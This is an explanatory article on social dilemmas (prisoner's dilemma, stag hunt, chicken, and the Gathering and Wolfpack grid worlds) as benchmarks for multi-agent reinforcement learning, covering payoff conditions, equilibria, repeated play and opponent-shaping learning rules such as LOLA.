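# Social dilemmas as benchmarks for reinforcement learning, and the social outcome metrics they need

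## What is a social dilemma, and how does a learning agent enter one?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by acting selfishly, yet everyone does worse when all of them do so. Economists, psychologists and biologists have studied social dilemmas for decades, mostly through small games with fixed payoffs. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted these games to study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They put several programs into one game and watch whether the group strips a shared orchard bare or keeps a shared river clean. Each program's own reward does not reliably show how the group fared, so researchers also need measures of the group's outcome.

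The classic case is a common pasture, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, while everyone who uses the land bears the damage from overgrazing. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, gave a numerical example. Ten herdsmen each graze one 1,000-pound bull on the pasture. An eleventh bull thins the grass so that every animal reaches only 900 pounds. Its owner now has 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, but the herd's total weight has fallen from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. The other nine herdsmen can reason in the same way. If each further bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal, adding a second bull benefits its owner until eight herdsmen have done so. By then, the 18 bulls weigh 3,600 pounds in total, and no herdsman has more than 400 pounds of cattle. A fishery has the same structure, with boats in place of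 bulls.

### Four payoffs and four inequalities

The smallest version has two players who each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. A table gives the payoffs, and game theorists call the whole thing a matrix game. Four letters cover every outcome:

- R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.
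- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a matrix game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting the other player or suffering exploitation.
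4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The third condition matters most when the same players meet repeatedly. Without it, they could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. The fourth gives players a reason to defect. A greedy player defects to exploit a cooperator, and a fearful one defects to avoid being exploited by a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, defines greed as T − R and fear as P − S and sets aside any thoughts or feelings the words suggest, so the terms apply to programs as well as people.

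Leibo and colleagues give three standard examples. In each cell below, the first number is the first player's payoff.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Putting these numbers into the inequalities gives:

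| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| R > P | 3 > 1 | 4 > 1 | 3 > 0 |
| R > S | 3 > 0 | 4 > 0 | 3 > 1 |
| 2R > T + S | 6 > 4 | 8 > 3 | 6 > 5 |
| Greed: T > R | 4 > 3 | no (3 < 4) | 4 > 3 |
| Fear: P > S | 1 > 0 | 1 > 0 | no (0 < 1) |

So all three games are social dilemmas. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives for defecting, greed and fear, while the stag hunt has only fear and chicken has only greed. Chicken only just meets the third condition, since players who take turns defecting average 2.5 each, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. If T were 6, taking turns would average 3.5, more than steady cooperation.

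The players in a social dilemma need not have the same payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) keeps the four conditions but applies them to each player's payoffs separately. Its example uses the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, in which a prosecutor separates two suspects and tempts each to confess. One suspect faces one year in prison if both stay silent, two if both confess, three for staying silent alone and none for confessing alone. The other has a prior conviction that adds five years to every outcome. Both still have greed and fear as motives to confess, although the second suspect's best result (five years) is worse than the first's worst (three years).

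Dawes used a narrower definition, in which defection must give a player a higher payoff *whatever the others do*, and all must still do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Of the three games, only the prisoner's dilemma meets this definition. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 but would have got 4 by cooperating. In chicken, a player who defects against a defector gets 0 but would have got 1 by cooperating. The pasture also fails under the assumption made above, since a tenth herdsman who adds a bull after the other nine have done so is left with nothing. Research on learning agents mostly uses the wider definition.

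### Nash equilibrium and Pareto improvement

Game theorists predict where self-interested players will settle by looking for a Nash equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines it as a set of policies from which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. You can find one in a payoff table by looking for a cell where neither player would gain by switching alone.

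In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player who alone abandons it drops from 1 to 0, while a player who alone abandons mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4. The stag hunt has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Chicken also has two, and in each of them one player defects and the other cooperates. If players can randomise, the stag hunt and chicken each have a third equilibrium, in which each player cooperates half the time and earns 2 on average, less than under mutual cooperation.

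A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one, since both players' payoffs rise from 1 to 3. Neither player can make this change alone, and once both cooperate, each has a reason to defect. Dawes calls an equilibrium like mutual defection in this game deficient. In the stag hunt, the same change raises both payoffs from 1 to 4, and neither player then has a reason to defect, but a player who switches to cooperation first gets 0 until the other follows.

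In Chicken, the unequal equilibria give one player 1 and the other 4. No Pareto improvement on them is possible, because the defector would lose a point in a move to 3 and 3. The same is true of exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are 0 and 4. Pareto improvement is therefore a weak standard. Judging 3 and 3 to be better for the group than 1 and 4 requires a rule for weighing one player's loss against another's gain.

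### Holding back and paying in

Cooperation means restraint on the pasture, but in other dilemmas it means contributing something. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes commons dilemmas from public goods dilemmas. In a commons dilemma, a personal benefit tempts each individual to deplete a shared resource. In a public goods dilemma, an individual must make a personal sacrifice to provide a shared resource, and the temptation is to leave that to others.

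Dawes describes a laboratory game for each. In the "take some" game, three players each hold up a red or a blue chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3 but costs every player, including its holder, a $1 fine. Everyone gets $1 if all three chips are blue and nothing if all three are red, yet any single player gains $1 by switching from blue to red. In the "give some" game, each of five players either keeps $8 or gives $3 to each of the other four. Everyone ends up with $12 if all give and $8 if all keep. A lone keeper gets $20 and a lone giver gets nothing, and keeping earns a player $8 more than giving whatever the others decide. The games differ in what a cooperator does and in the size of the stakes, but in both, each player earns more by defecting even though everyone earns less if all defect than if all cooperate.

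Hughes and colleagues built a commons dilemma, Harvest, and a public goods dilemma, Cleanup, for learning agents. Both take place on a two-dimensional grid where an apple is worth 1 point. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby, and a patch with no apples left never recovers. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when waste fills the water supply, so some agents must leave the orchard to clear the waste, which earns them no points.

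### From player to learning agent

Unlike the herdsman in Hardin's story, who knows what a bull is worth, a reinforcement learning agent starts with no knowledge of what anything is worth. At each step it receives an observation, which in Harvest is an image of the squares around it, and chooses an action, such as stepping forward or turning. It then receives a reward, a single number that is 1 if it has just eaten an apple. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from observations, and it learns by changing the policy to get more reward. One run of the game is an episode, and the sum of an agent's rewards over an episode is its return.

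Most algorithms maximise a *discounted* return, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues set γ at 0.99 in episodes of 1,000 steps, which makes a reward 100 steps away worth about 37 percent of an immediate one and a reward 500 steps away worth less than 1 percent. In a commons, an agent therefore gets the full value of an apple it eats now, while the future apples lost as a result may barely reduce its return.

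Leibo and colleagues trained their agents by a version of Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(o, a), of the discounted return it can expect after taking action a on observation o. When the action has brought a reward r and a new observation o′, the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a))

The maximum is over the actions a′ open to the agent next, and the step size α sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate. A neural network stores the estimates because there are too many possible images to list. To explore, the agents acted at random at first, and by the end of training they took a random action one time in ten. The rest of the time, they chose the action with the highest estimate.

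### Several learners in one environment

*Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook, mainly treats the case of a single agent that observes the full state of its environment. Social dilemmas drop both simplifications. The usual model is then a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It consists of:

- a set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment;
- a set of actions for every player;
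- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the players' actions together;
- a reward function for every player, which again depends on the state and on everyone's actions;
- under partial observation, a rule that fixes which part of the state each player sees.

In the grid worlds of Leibo and colleagues, an agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 from side to side. Player i tries to maximise its own expected discounted return, E[Σ γ^t r_i(t)], where r_i(t) is its reward at step t. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) write of their own version, in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, that "there is no team reward". A Markov game with one state and one step is a matrix game, a limiting case that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works out in detail. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma when the long-run payoffs of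 whole policies satisfy the four inequalities.

Social dilemmas are general-sum Markov games, in which the players' rewards need not be opposed or shared. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) use football to distinguish shared goals, mixed motives and social dilemmas. Teammates who care only about winning share one goal. If each of them is also paid a bonus for scoring, their motives become mixed, because a player may shoot when a pass would serve the team better. If the opposing manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, the team faces a social dilemma.

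A zero-sum game cannot be a dilemma of this kind, because one player's gain is the other's loss. When both players of a symmetric zero-sum game make the same choice, they receive equal payoffs that must sum to zero, so R and P are both 0 and the first inequality fails.

In a team game, all agents receive one common reward. If each player of the prisoner's dilemma above received the pair's total, each would get 6 when both cooperated, 4 when only one did and 2 when neither did, so cooperating would bring a higher reward whatever the partner did. A common reward always removes greed, because it makes S and T equal and the second inequality puts R above S. Fear can remain, however. If R is 4, P is 1 and both S and T are 0, a player who expects its partner to defect still does better to defect. Team games also have their own difficulty, which Du and colleagues discuss at length. Agents cannot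 tell from a shared reward whose action earned it, and some may learn to do nothing while the others work.

The simplest approach in a general-sum game is independent learning, which Du and colleagues trace to work by Tan in 1993. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. But the other agents are learning too. Ozdaglar (2021) points out in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that classical reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, one whose rules stay fixed while the agent learns, and so doesn't account for other agents' adaptation.

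The stag hunt is a simple example of the effect. If the partner cooperates in a share p of rounds and neither agent remembers earlier rounds, cooperating earns 4p per round on average and defecting earns 2p + 1. At p = 0.6 cooperating is better, by 2.4 to 2.2. At p = 0.4 defecting is better, by 1.8 to 1.6. The payoff table is the same in both cases, and only the partner's policy has changed. If the agent responds by defecting more often, it lowers the p that its partner faces, which gives the partner more reason to defect too.

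In the prisoner's dilemma, learning agents drift only toward defection, because defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the probability p that the other agent cooperates. Two agents that start by choosing at random earn 2 each on average. As both learn to defect, each improves its choice given what the other is doing, but their average falls to 1.

Leibo and colleagues treat this instability as a property of the real situations their games model, rather than trying to remove it, and ask "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" Plain independent learners often produce bad effects. Mohamed and colleagues report that such learners fail to cooperate in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, which are the same two types of game that Hughes and colleagues use, and in Escape Room, where some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever before others can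 leave.

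## Why test learning agents on the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken?

When a group of learners fails to cooperate in Clean Up, the cause is hard to find. The agents may not have learned that clearing waste makes apples grow, they may know this but move too clumsily to reach the waste, or they may be able to do the job but leave it to each other. Matrix games largely rule out the first two causes, because agents have little to discover and don't have to navigate. Researchers can also work out the equilibria from the payoff table before training, so they can distinguish an algorithm that finds no equilibrium from one that finds a bad one.

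### A different obstacle in each game

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives an agent 1 more unit of reward than cooperating, so two agents that play single rounds and learn to defect have learned correctly. Their poor joint outcome comes from the incentives, and better estimates of the payoffs won't improve it. The single-round game mainly tests whether the algorithm works, because an agent that keeps cooperating has failed to maximise its own reward.

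The stag hunt gives players no greed motive for defecting, so the obstacle to cooperation is trust. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 2p + 1, so cooperation is the better choice when p is above 1/2. An experimenter can make cooperation riskier without making it less valuable by raising P, the payoff for mutual defection, from 1 to 2. Defecting then earns p + 2 on average, and the threshold rises to 2/3. Mutual cooperation still pays 4 and is still an equilibrium, but against a partner who cooperates 60 percent of the time, defecting now earns 2.6 and cooperating 2.4.

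*Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* uses a stag hunt to study coordination by itself. Its payoffs for R, T, P and S are 3, 1, 0 and −2, which also put the threshold at 1/2. Optimistic learners, which give extra weight to an action's better possible outcomes, coordinated more successfully. Optimism could not favour cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting has a better best case (4 against 3) and a better worst case (1 against 0).

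Chicken has greed but no fear, and the obstacle is deciding who gives way. If a player's partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p + 1 on average and defecting earns 4p, so the player does best by doing the opposite of what its partner usually does. The two actions are equally good at p = 1/2. If both players cooperate at that rate, a quarter of their rounds end in mutual defection, and they average 2 each instead of the 3 they would earn by always cooperating. Agents that adjust step by step are unlikely to stay at this balance. If one cooperates slightly more than half the time, the other does better by defecting, which gives the first more reason to cooperate, until the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 4.

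| Game | When cooperating pays more | Where self-interested learners settle | Payoffs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Never | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt | p above 1/2 | Both cooperate or both defect, depending on how they start | 4, 4 or 1, 1 |
| Chicken | p below 1/2 | One gives way | 1, 4 |

### Repeated play and the folk theorem

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a harder test when the same two agents keep meeting and remember what happened. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects once, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. With a discount factor γ, permanent cooperation is worth

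3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

A player who defects gets 4 immediately and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − γ) + γ, which means γ must be at least 1/3. At γ = 0.2, defection is worth 4.25 and cooperation 3.75, while at γ = 0.5, cooperation is worth 6 and defection 5.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player who defects against it once and cooperates in the next round gets 4 and 0 over the two rounds, instead of 3 and 3, so the threshold is again 1/3.

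In chicken, a threat of permanent mutual defection is hard to believe, because the player who carries it out gets 0 and could get 1 by giving way. A threat to keep defecting while the offender gives way is credible, because that outcome is an equilibrium of a single round. This punishment leaves the offender with 1 per round, and the threshold is again 1/3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, threats to punish defection work only if the players don't know which round is the last. In a known last round, neither player can threaten future punishment, so both defect. That removes the threat from the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument doesn't apply to chicken, because a single round has several equilibria and the players can choose between them based on earlier conduct. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, stop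 after 100 rounds, which they consider long enough for small networks to behave as they would in an endless game. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, give language models eight rounds and treat tit-for-tat as an equilibrium, which is correct only if the players cannot tell which round is the last.

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, because cooperating with a player who always defects only lowers one's own payoff. The game also has many other equilibria. According to the folk theorems, sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce, provided that each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself an average payoff of 1 by always defecting.

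Some of these equilibria are very unequal. In one, the players alternate between a round of mutual cooperation and a round in which the first player exploits the second, and any deviation triggers permanent defection. The first player averages 3.5 and the second 1.5. If the second player's discount factor is at least about 0.77, it does better to accept this than to deviate. Even for players who remember only the last round, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four types of symmetric equilibrium: both players cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or they use "equalizers", strategies that fix the other player's payoff whatever that player does.

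Reaching an equilibrium in a repeated game therefore does not prove that a learning rule has succeeded. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues note in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) that Nash equilibria can be arbitrarily bad, and that a learning rule has to aim for a good one. Researchers test which equilibrium a learning rule reaches, usually from a random start.

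### Tournaments and early learners

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in 1980 with a tournament in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. *Multi-Agent RL*, an online tutorial, gives the payoffs as 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Tit-for-tat won by earning the highest total payoff.

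A tit-for-tat player never outscores its partner, because it defects only after the partner has done so. It can still win a tournament on total score, depending on which other strategies enter. In ten-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs, where every strategy also plays a copy of itself, tit-for-tat loses to a permanent defector by 9 to 14. But it earns 30 against its own copy, while the defector earns only 10 against its copy, so tit-for-tat wins this two-strategy tournament by 39 to 24. If a player who always cooperates joins, tit-for-tat earns 30 against it and the defector earns 50, so the defector wins with 74 to tit-for-tat's 69. An agent's score on any benchmark with a fixed set of partners likewise depends on which partners are included.

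Axelrod's programs followed fixed rules. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked whether Q-learning agents could learn their own strategies. They tested various Q-learning agents against a tit-for-tat player in some experiments and against another Q-learner in others. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. For an agent that remembers its own last move, a tit-for-tat partner is an environment with two states and fixed rules. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has just cooperated can expect a discounted return of 30 if it cooperates again and 28.3 if it defects, and Q-learning can learn this difference.

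Another learner was a harder partner because it kept changing and had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Agents that could learn to cooperate with a partner that consistently reciprocated failed to do so when the partner was also learning.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) cites Sandholm and Crites' work as a demonstration that simple learners tend to end up defecting permanently. Their own summary is more mixed. All their agents had difficulty with other learners, but those with longer histories, lookup tables instead of recurrent networks, and longer exploration did best.

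Other learning models do reach cooperation. Flache and Macy (2002) combined two of them, the Bush–Mosteller and Roth–Erev models, into one general model. Both predict what Flache and Macy call stochastic collusion, in which agents arrive by chance at a cooperative equilibrium that then reinforces itself. In a Bush–Mosteller model with a fixed aspiration level, an agent repeats an action more often when the payoff exceeds that level and less often when it falls short. If the level is 2, mutual cooperation (3 each) exceeds it for both agents, mutual defection (1 each) falls short for both, and exploitation falls short for the cooperator, so only mutual cooperation is stable. If the level is 0.5, mutual defection also exceeds it for both agents, and they can get stuck there. Flache and Macy report that combining the models exposed hidden assumptions that limit how general the prediction of stochastic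 collusion is.

The result also depends on what the agents choose between. Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, had agents learn which whole strategy to play instead of which single move. Grim trigger was the most frequent choice in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt and chicken, the most frequent choices were grim trigger and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Pairs that settled quickly ended up cooperating, while very slow pairs did not. These agents could choose reciprocal strategies from the start, whereas a Q-learner must build reciprocity from single moves. Such differences between experiments help explain why *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* calls the conditions under which individual learners come to cooperate contested.

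### Taking account of the partner's learning

An independent learner treats its partner as scenery. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule, LOLA for short, under which an agent anticipates how its partner is about to learn and tries to influence it. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent's policy consists of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policy parameters, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected discounted returns. One update of agent 1 then goes as follows:

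1. A naive learner would hold θ₂ fixed and move θ₁ a small step in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂).
2. The LOLA agent first predicts the step that its partner will take as a naive learner, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂ and η is the size of the step.
3. It then moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the partner has learned.

With a step size of δ, this gives approximately

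change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive update. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when its partner's policy shifts, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how much agent 1 can change the direction of that shift.

A single round leaves no room for such influence. If the agents cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂, agent 2's expected payoff at 4, 3, 1 and 0 is 1 + 3p₁ − p₂. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 whatever agent 1 does, so LOLA's extra term is zero. Now suppose agent 1 remembers the last round, and cooperates with probability c if its partner cooperated and d if its partner defected. An extra act of cooperation still loses agent 2 a point, but it also raises the chance that agent 1 cooperates in the next round by c − d, which is worth 3γ(c − d). Tit-for-tat has c − d = 1, so agent 2 gains by cooperating with it when γ exceeds 1/3, the same threshold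 as before. Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA agent takes into account that widening the gap between c and d will teach its partner to cooperate, and it gains 3 points for each round in which the partner has learned to do so.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs with a discount factor of 0.96 and payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 for the exploiter and −3 for the exploited player. With exact gradients, they put the probability of tit-for-tat play at 81.0 percent for LOLA agents and 20.8 percent for naive ones, with average rewards of −1.06 and −1.98. The 20.8 percent can't mean that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated, since their average reward would then have been about −1.8. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, the tit-for-tat figure for LOLA fell to 66.4 percent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that tit-for-tat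 surprised the researchers.

Foerster and colleagues also tested whether an agent would want to adopt LOLA. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. When one of them switched to LOLA, it got −1.28 and its naive partner got −1.54. Two LOLA agents got −1.04 each. Switching raises an agent's reward whichever rule its partner uses, so the choice between these two rules is not itself a social dilemma. Using a more elaborate version of the rule to anticipate a LOLA partner's learning did not raise an agent's reward. They left open whether an adversary that searches more widely could exploit LOLA.

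A LOLA agent must know its partner's parameters or estimate them from behaviour. In a small coin-collecting game, where cooperators take only coins of their own colour, estimating the parameters cut the share of matching coins from about 80 percent to about 60 percent. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use it. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn, and notes that LOLA can push agents away from a stable solution.

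### Later ways to shape a partner

Newer methods drop one or both requirements. Meulemans and colleagues give a learning-aware agent a memory that spans many games, so it can observe how its partner changes. The partner updates its policy after each batch of games. When the learning-aware agent updates its own policy, it credits each action with the rewards that followed in the current game and in later ones. It can therefore learn that a certain way of playing makes partners more cooperative, without knowing their parameters or learning rule.

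Against naive learners, the agents of Meulemans and colleagues learned extortion. They made cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping the larger share, as in the lopsided schedule above. When two extortionists met, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both became cooperative. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents reached robust cooperation, whereas a group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Agents that never see a partner learn have no evidence that their own behaviour can change the partner's.

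Weis and colleagues removed the division between naive and learning-aware agents. Their agents use sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game and can adapt to a partner during play without changing their weights. Each agent plays half its games against another learner and half against a player whose five cooperation probabilities are drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner it faces. Over ten random seeds, the agents learned to cooperate with one another under two different learning algorithms. They ended up in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues either removed the random players or revealed the partner's identity or policy at the start.

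To find out why, they rebuilt the process in stages. An agent trained only against random players learned to identify its partner's type and play the best response within a single game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt. Finally, they paired two extortionists, whose play became more cooperative, first within each game and then through changes to their weights. These experiments make a good case for the explanation in this one game. The cooperation also depends partly on the mix of training partners, so a score for the algorithm that leaves out the mix would be hard to interpret.

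Advantage Alignment, by Duque and colleagues, is a simpler way to shape the partner. An action's advantage is how much its expected return exceeds the average for that situation. The method adds to the ordinary update a term that multiplies the agent's accumulated past advantages by the partner's current advantage. The agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit its partner if things have been going well for the agent, and less likely if they have been going badly. The method requires an estimate of the partner's advantages, but no imagined learning step. In 16-round games with a discount factor of 0.9, it produced a policy close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that LOLA's extra term has a similar form. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models.

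An agent can shape its partner's behavior to exploit the partner rather than cooperate with it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language model agent held its partner to an average of 0.1 per round, below the payoff for mutual defection. Any player of the prisoner's dilemma can secure at least the mutual-defection payoff by always defecting. The partner had therefore failed to learn its best reply, and the outcome was not an equilibrium.

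### The limits of one labelled choice

The main objection to all these experiments is that matrix games oversimplify cooperation. Leibo and colleagues point out that these games treat cooperation as a single action, whereas in life it is a pattern of behaviour over time. An agent that chooses the action labelled "cooperate" has not had to learn which behaviour helps the group or how to carry it out. Real cooperation also comes in degrees, and people can often see what others are starting to do before they commit themselves. Leibo and colleagues built two grid-world games that both reduce to a prisoner's dilemma in a payoff table, yet the same change in conditions can encourage cooperation in one and discourage it in the other.

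A learning method's success can be fragile even without a grid world. M-FOS, an earlier shaping method, reached cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when each policy was a small table of probabilities and returns were calculated exactly. When Meulemans and colleagues used its update rule to train a recurrent network on noisy samples of play from the same game, the whole group defected. A good result with exact returns therefore supports the idea behind a learning rule, but it is much weaker evidence that the rule will work in practice.

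Matrix games are still better for finding out why a learning rule fails. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few learning steps ahead but end up with low rewards when they look many steps ahead, because each tries to extort the other. To rule out plain defection, the usual explanation for low rewards on both sides, they froze the policy of an agent that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The new learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms, which it would have had no reason to do with a permanent defector. The agents' rewards improved when they added a term to the update that rewards a good reply to the partner's current policy.

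## What do dilemmas played out over time test that one-choice games cannot?

In a matrix game, the experimenter sets the payoffs R, P, S and T before anyone plays. A grid world has no payoff table, and none of its actions is labelled "cooperate". Stepping forward may help the group in one place and hurt it in another. To show that a grid world contains a social dilemma, researchers must find policies that count as cooperating or defecting, run them together, and measure their rewards.

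Leibo and colleagues built their definition on this procedure. A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two sets of policies with no member in common, one for cooperation and one for defection. Take a policy C from one set and D from the other, and write V(X, Y) for the expected discounted return of a player who follows X while its partner follows Y, starting from a given state. Then:

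- R = V(C, C)
- S = V(C, D)
- T = V(D, C)
- P = V(D, D)

The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if these returns satisfy the four inequalities for matrix games from at least one starting state.

Cooperation over time comes in degrees, so some policies may belong to neither the cooperating set nor the defecting set. The experimenter picks a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between have no label.

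### Filling in the table by experiment

Nobody can work out these returns by hand for a game played on images over 1,000 steps, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them:

1. They trained pairs of agents under different conditions, some of which favoured cooperation and others defection.
2. They used the behaviour measure to sort the resulting policies into cooperators and defectors.
3. They drew one policy for each player and let the two play an episode.
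4. They entered the returns in the matching cell of a two-by-two table, and repeated the draw until the averages settled.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix. It describes the choice a player would face if it had to pick a cooperating or defecting policy at the start and keep it for the whole episode.

In Gathering, the first of the two games, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple grows back a fixed number of steps after a player takes it. Each player can also fire a beam in a straight line, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting the other player earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples alone while that player is out. The measure of defection was how often an agent fired, relative to the time both players were present.

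Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a player stayed out of the game after two hits. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or removal was long. These differences appeared early in training, and where the firing rate changed with further learning, it nearly always rose.

For the payoff matrices, policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals served as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals served as defectors. Some settings of the game were not dilemmas, but most of the others had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Greed comes from the chance to remove the rival and take every apple. Fear arises because two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never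 does.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are inside the radius, because two are assumed to protect the carcass better from scavengers. Cooperation was measured by the average number of wolves present at a capture, which runs from 1 to 2. A larger group bonus or a wider radius led to more joint captures. The agents found two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and hunted together, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other before touching it.

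Here the cooperators were trained with a wide radius and a large bonus, and the defectors with a narrow radius and a small bonus. Depending on the settings, the payoff matrix was a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken.

### Similar payoffs, different learning problems

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents rather than the environment, and recorded how much they defected.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
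|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | rises | rises |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | falls | falls |
| Larger neural network | rises | falls |

"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" uses the effect of network size as its main evidence that payoff tables leave out something important. In Gathering, peaceful collecting requires little attention to the other player, while defecting requires aiming at the other player as it moves. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf can ignore its partner, while joint hunting requires each wolf to adjust to where the other is. In both games a bigger network made the harder behaviour easier to learn, but that behaviour was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. A prisoner's dilemma table for each game would not, on its own, give an experimenter any reason to expect this difference.

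This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not isolate it. It compares the games across a range of apple growth times and group bonuses, rather than at one setting of each game with matching payoffs. Wolfpack can also be a stag hunt or chicken, so some of the difference between the games might come from their incentives. A cleaner test would match the two payoff matrices before changing the size of the network.

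In Gathering, agents with a higher discount factor, which are more patient, defected more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience makes cooperation possible, because defection is rewarded immediately and punished later. Gathering reverses this order, because a player who stops to aim at its rival gives up apples now and is rewarded later, while the rival is away. The exception was when apples grew back too fast for one player to collect them all, since removing the rival then brought no benefit at any discount factor.

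More stored experience reduced defection in both games, but apparently for different reasons. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering it helped agents dodge the beam more than aim it, while in Wolfpack it gave them more chances to learn to hunt together.

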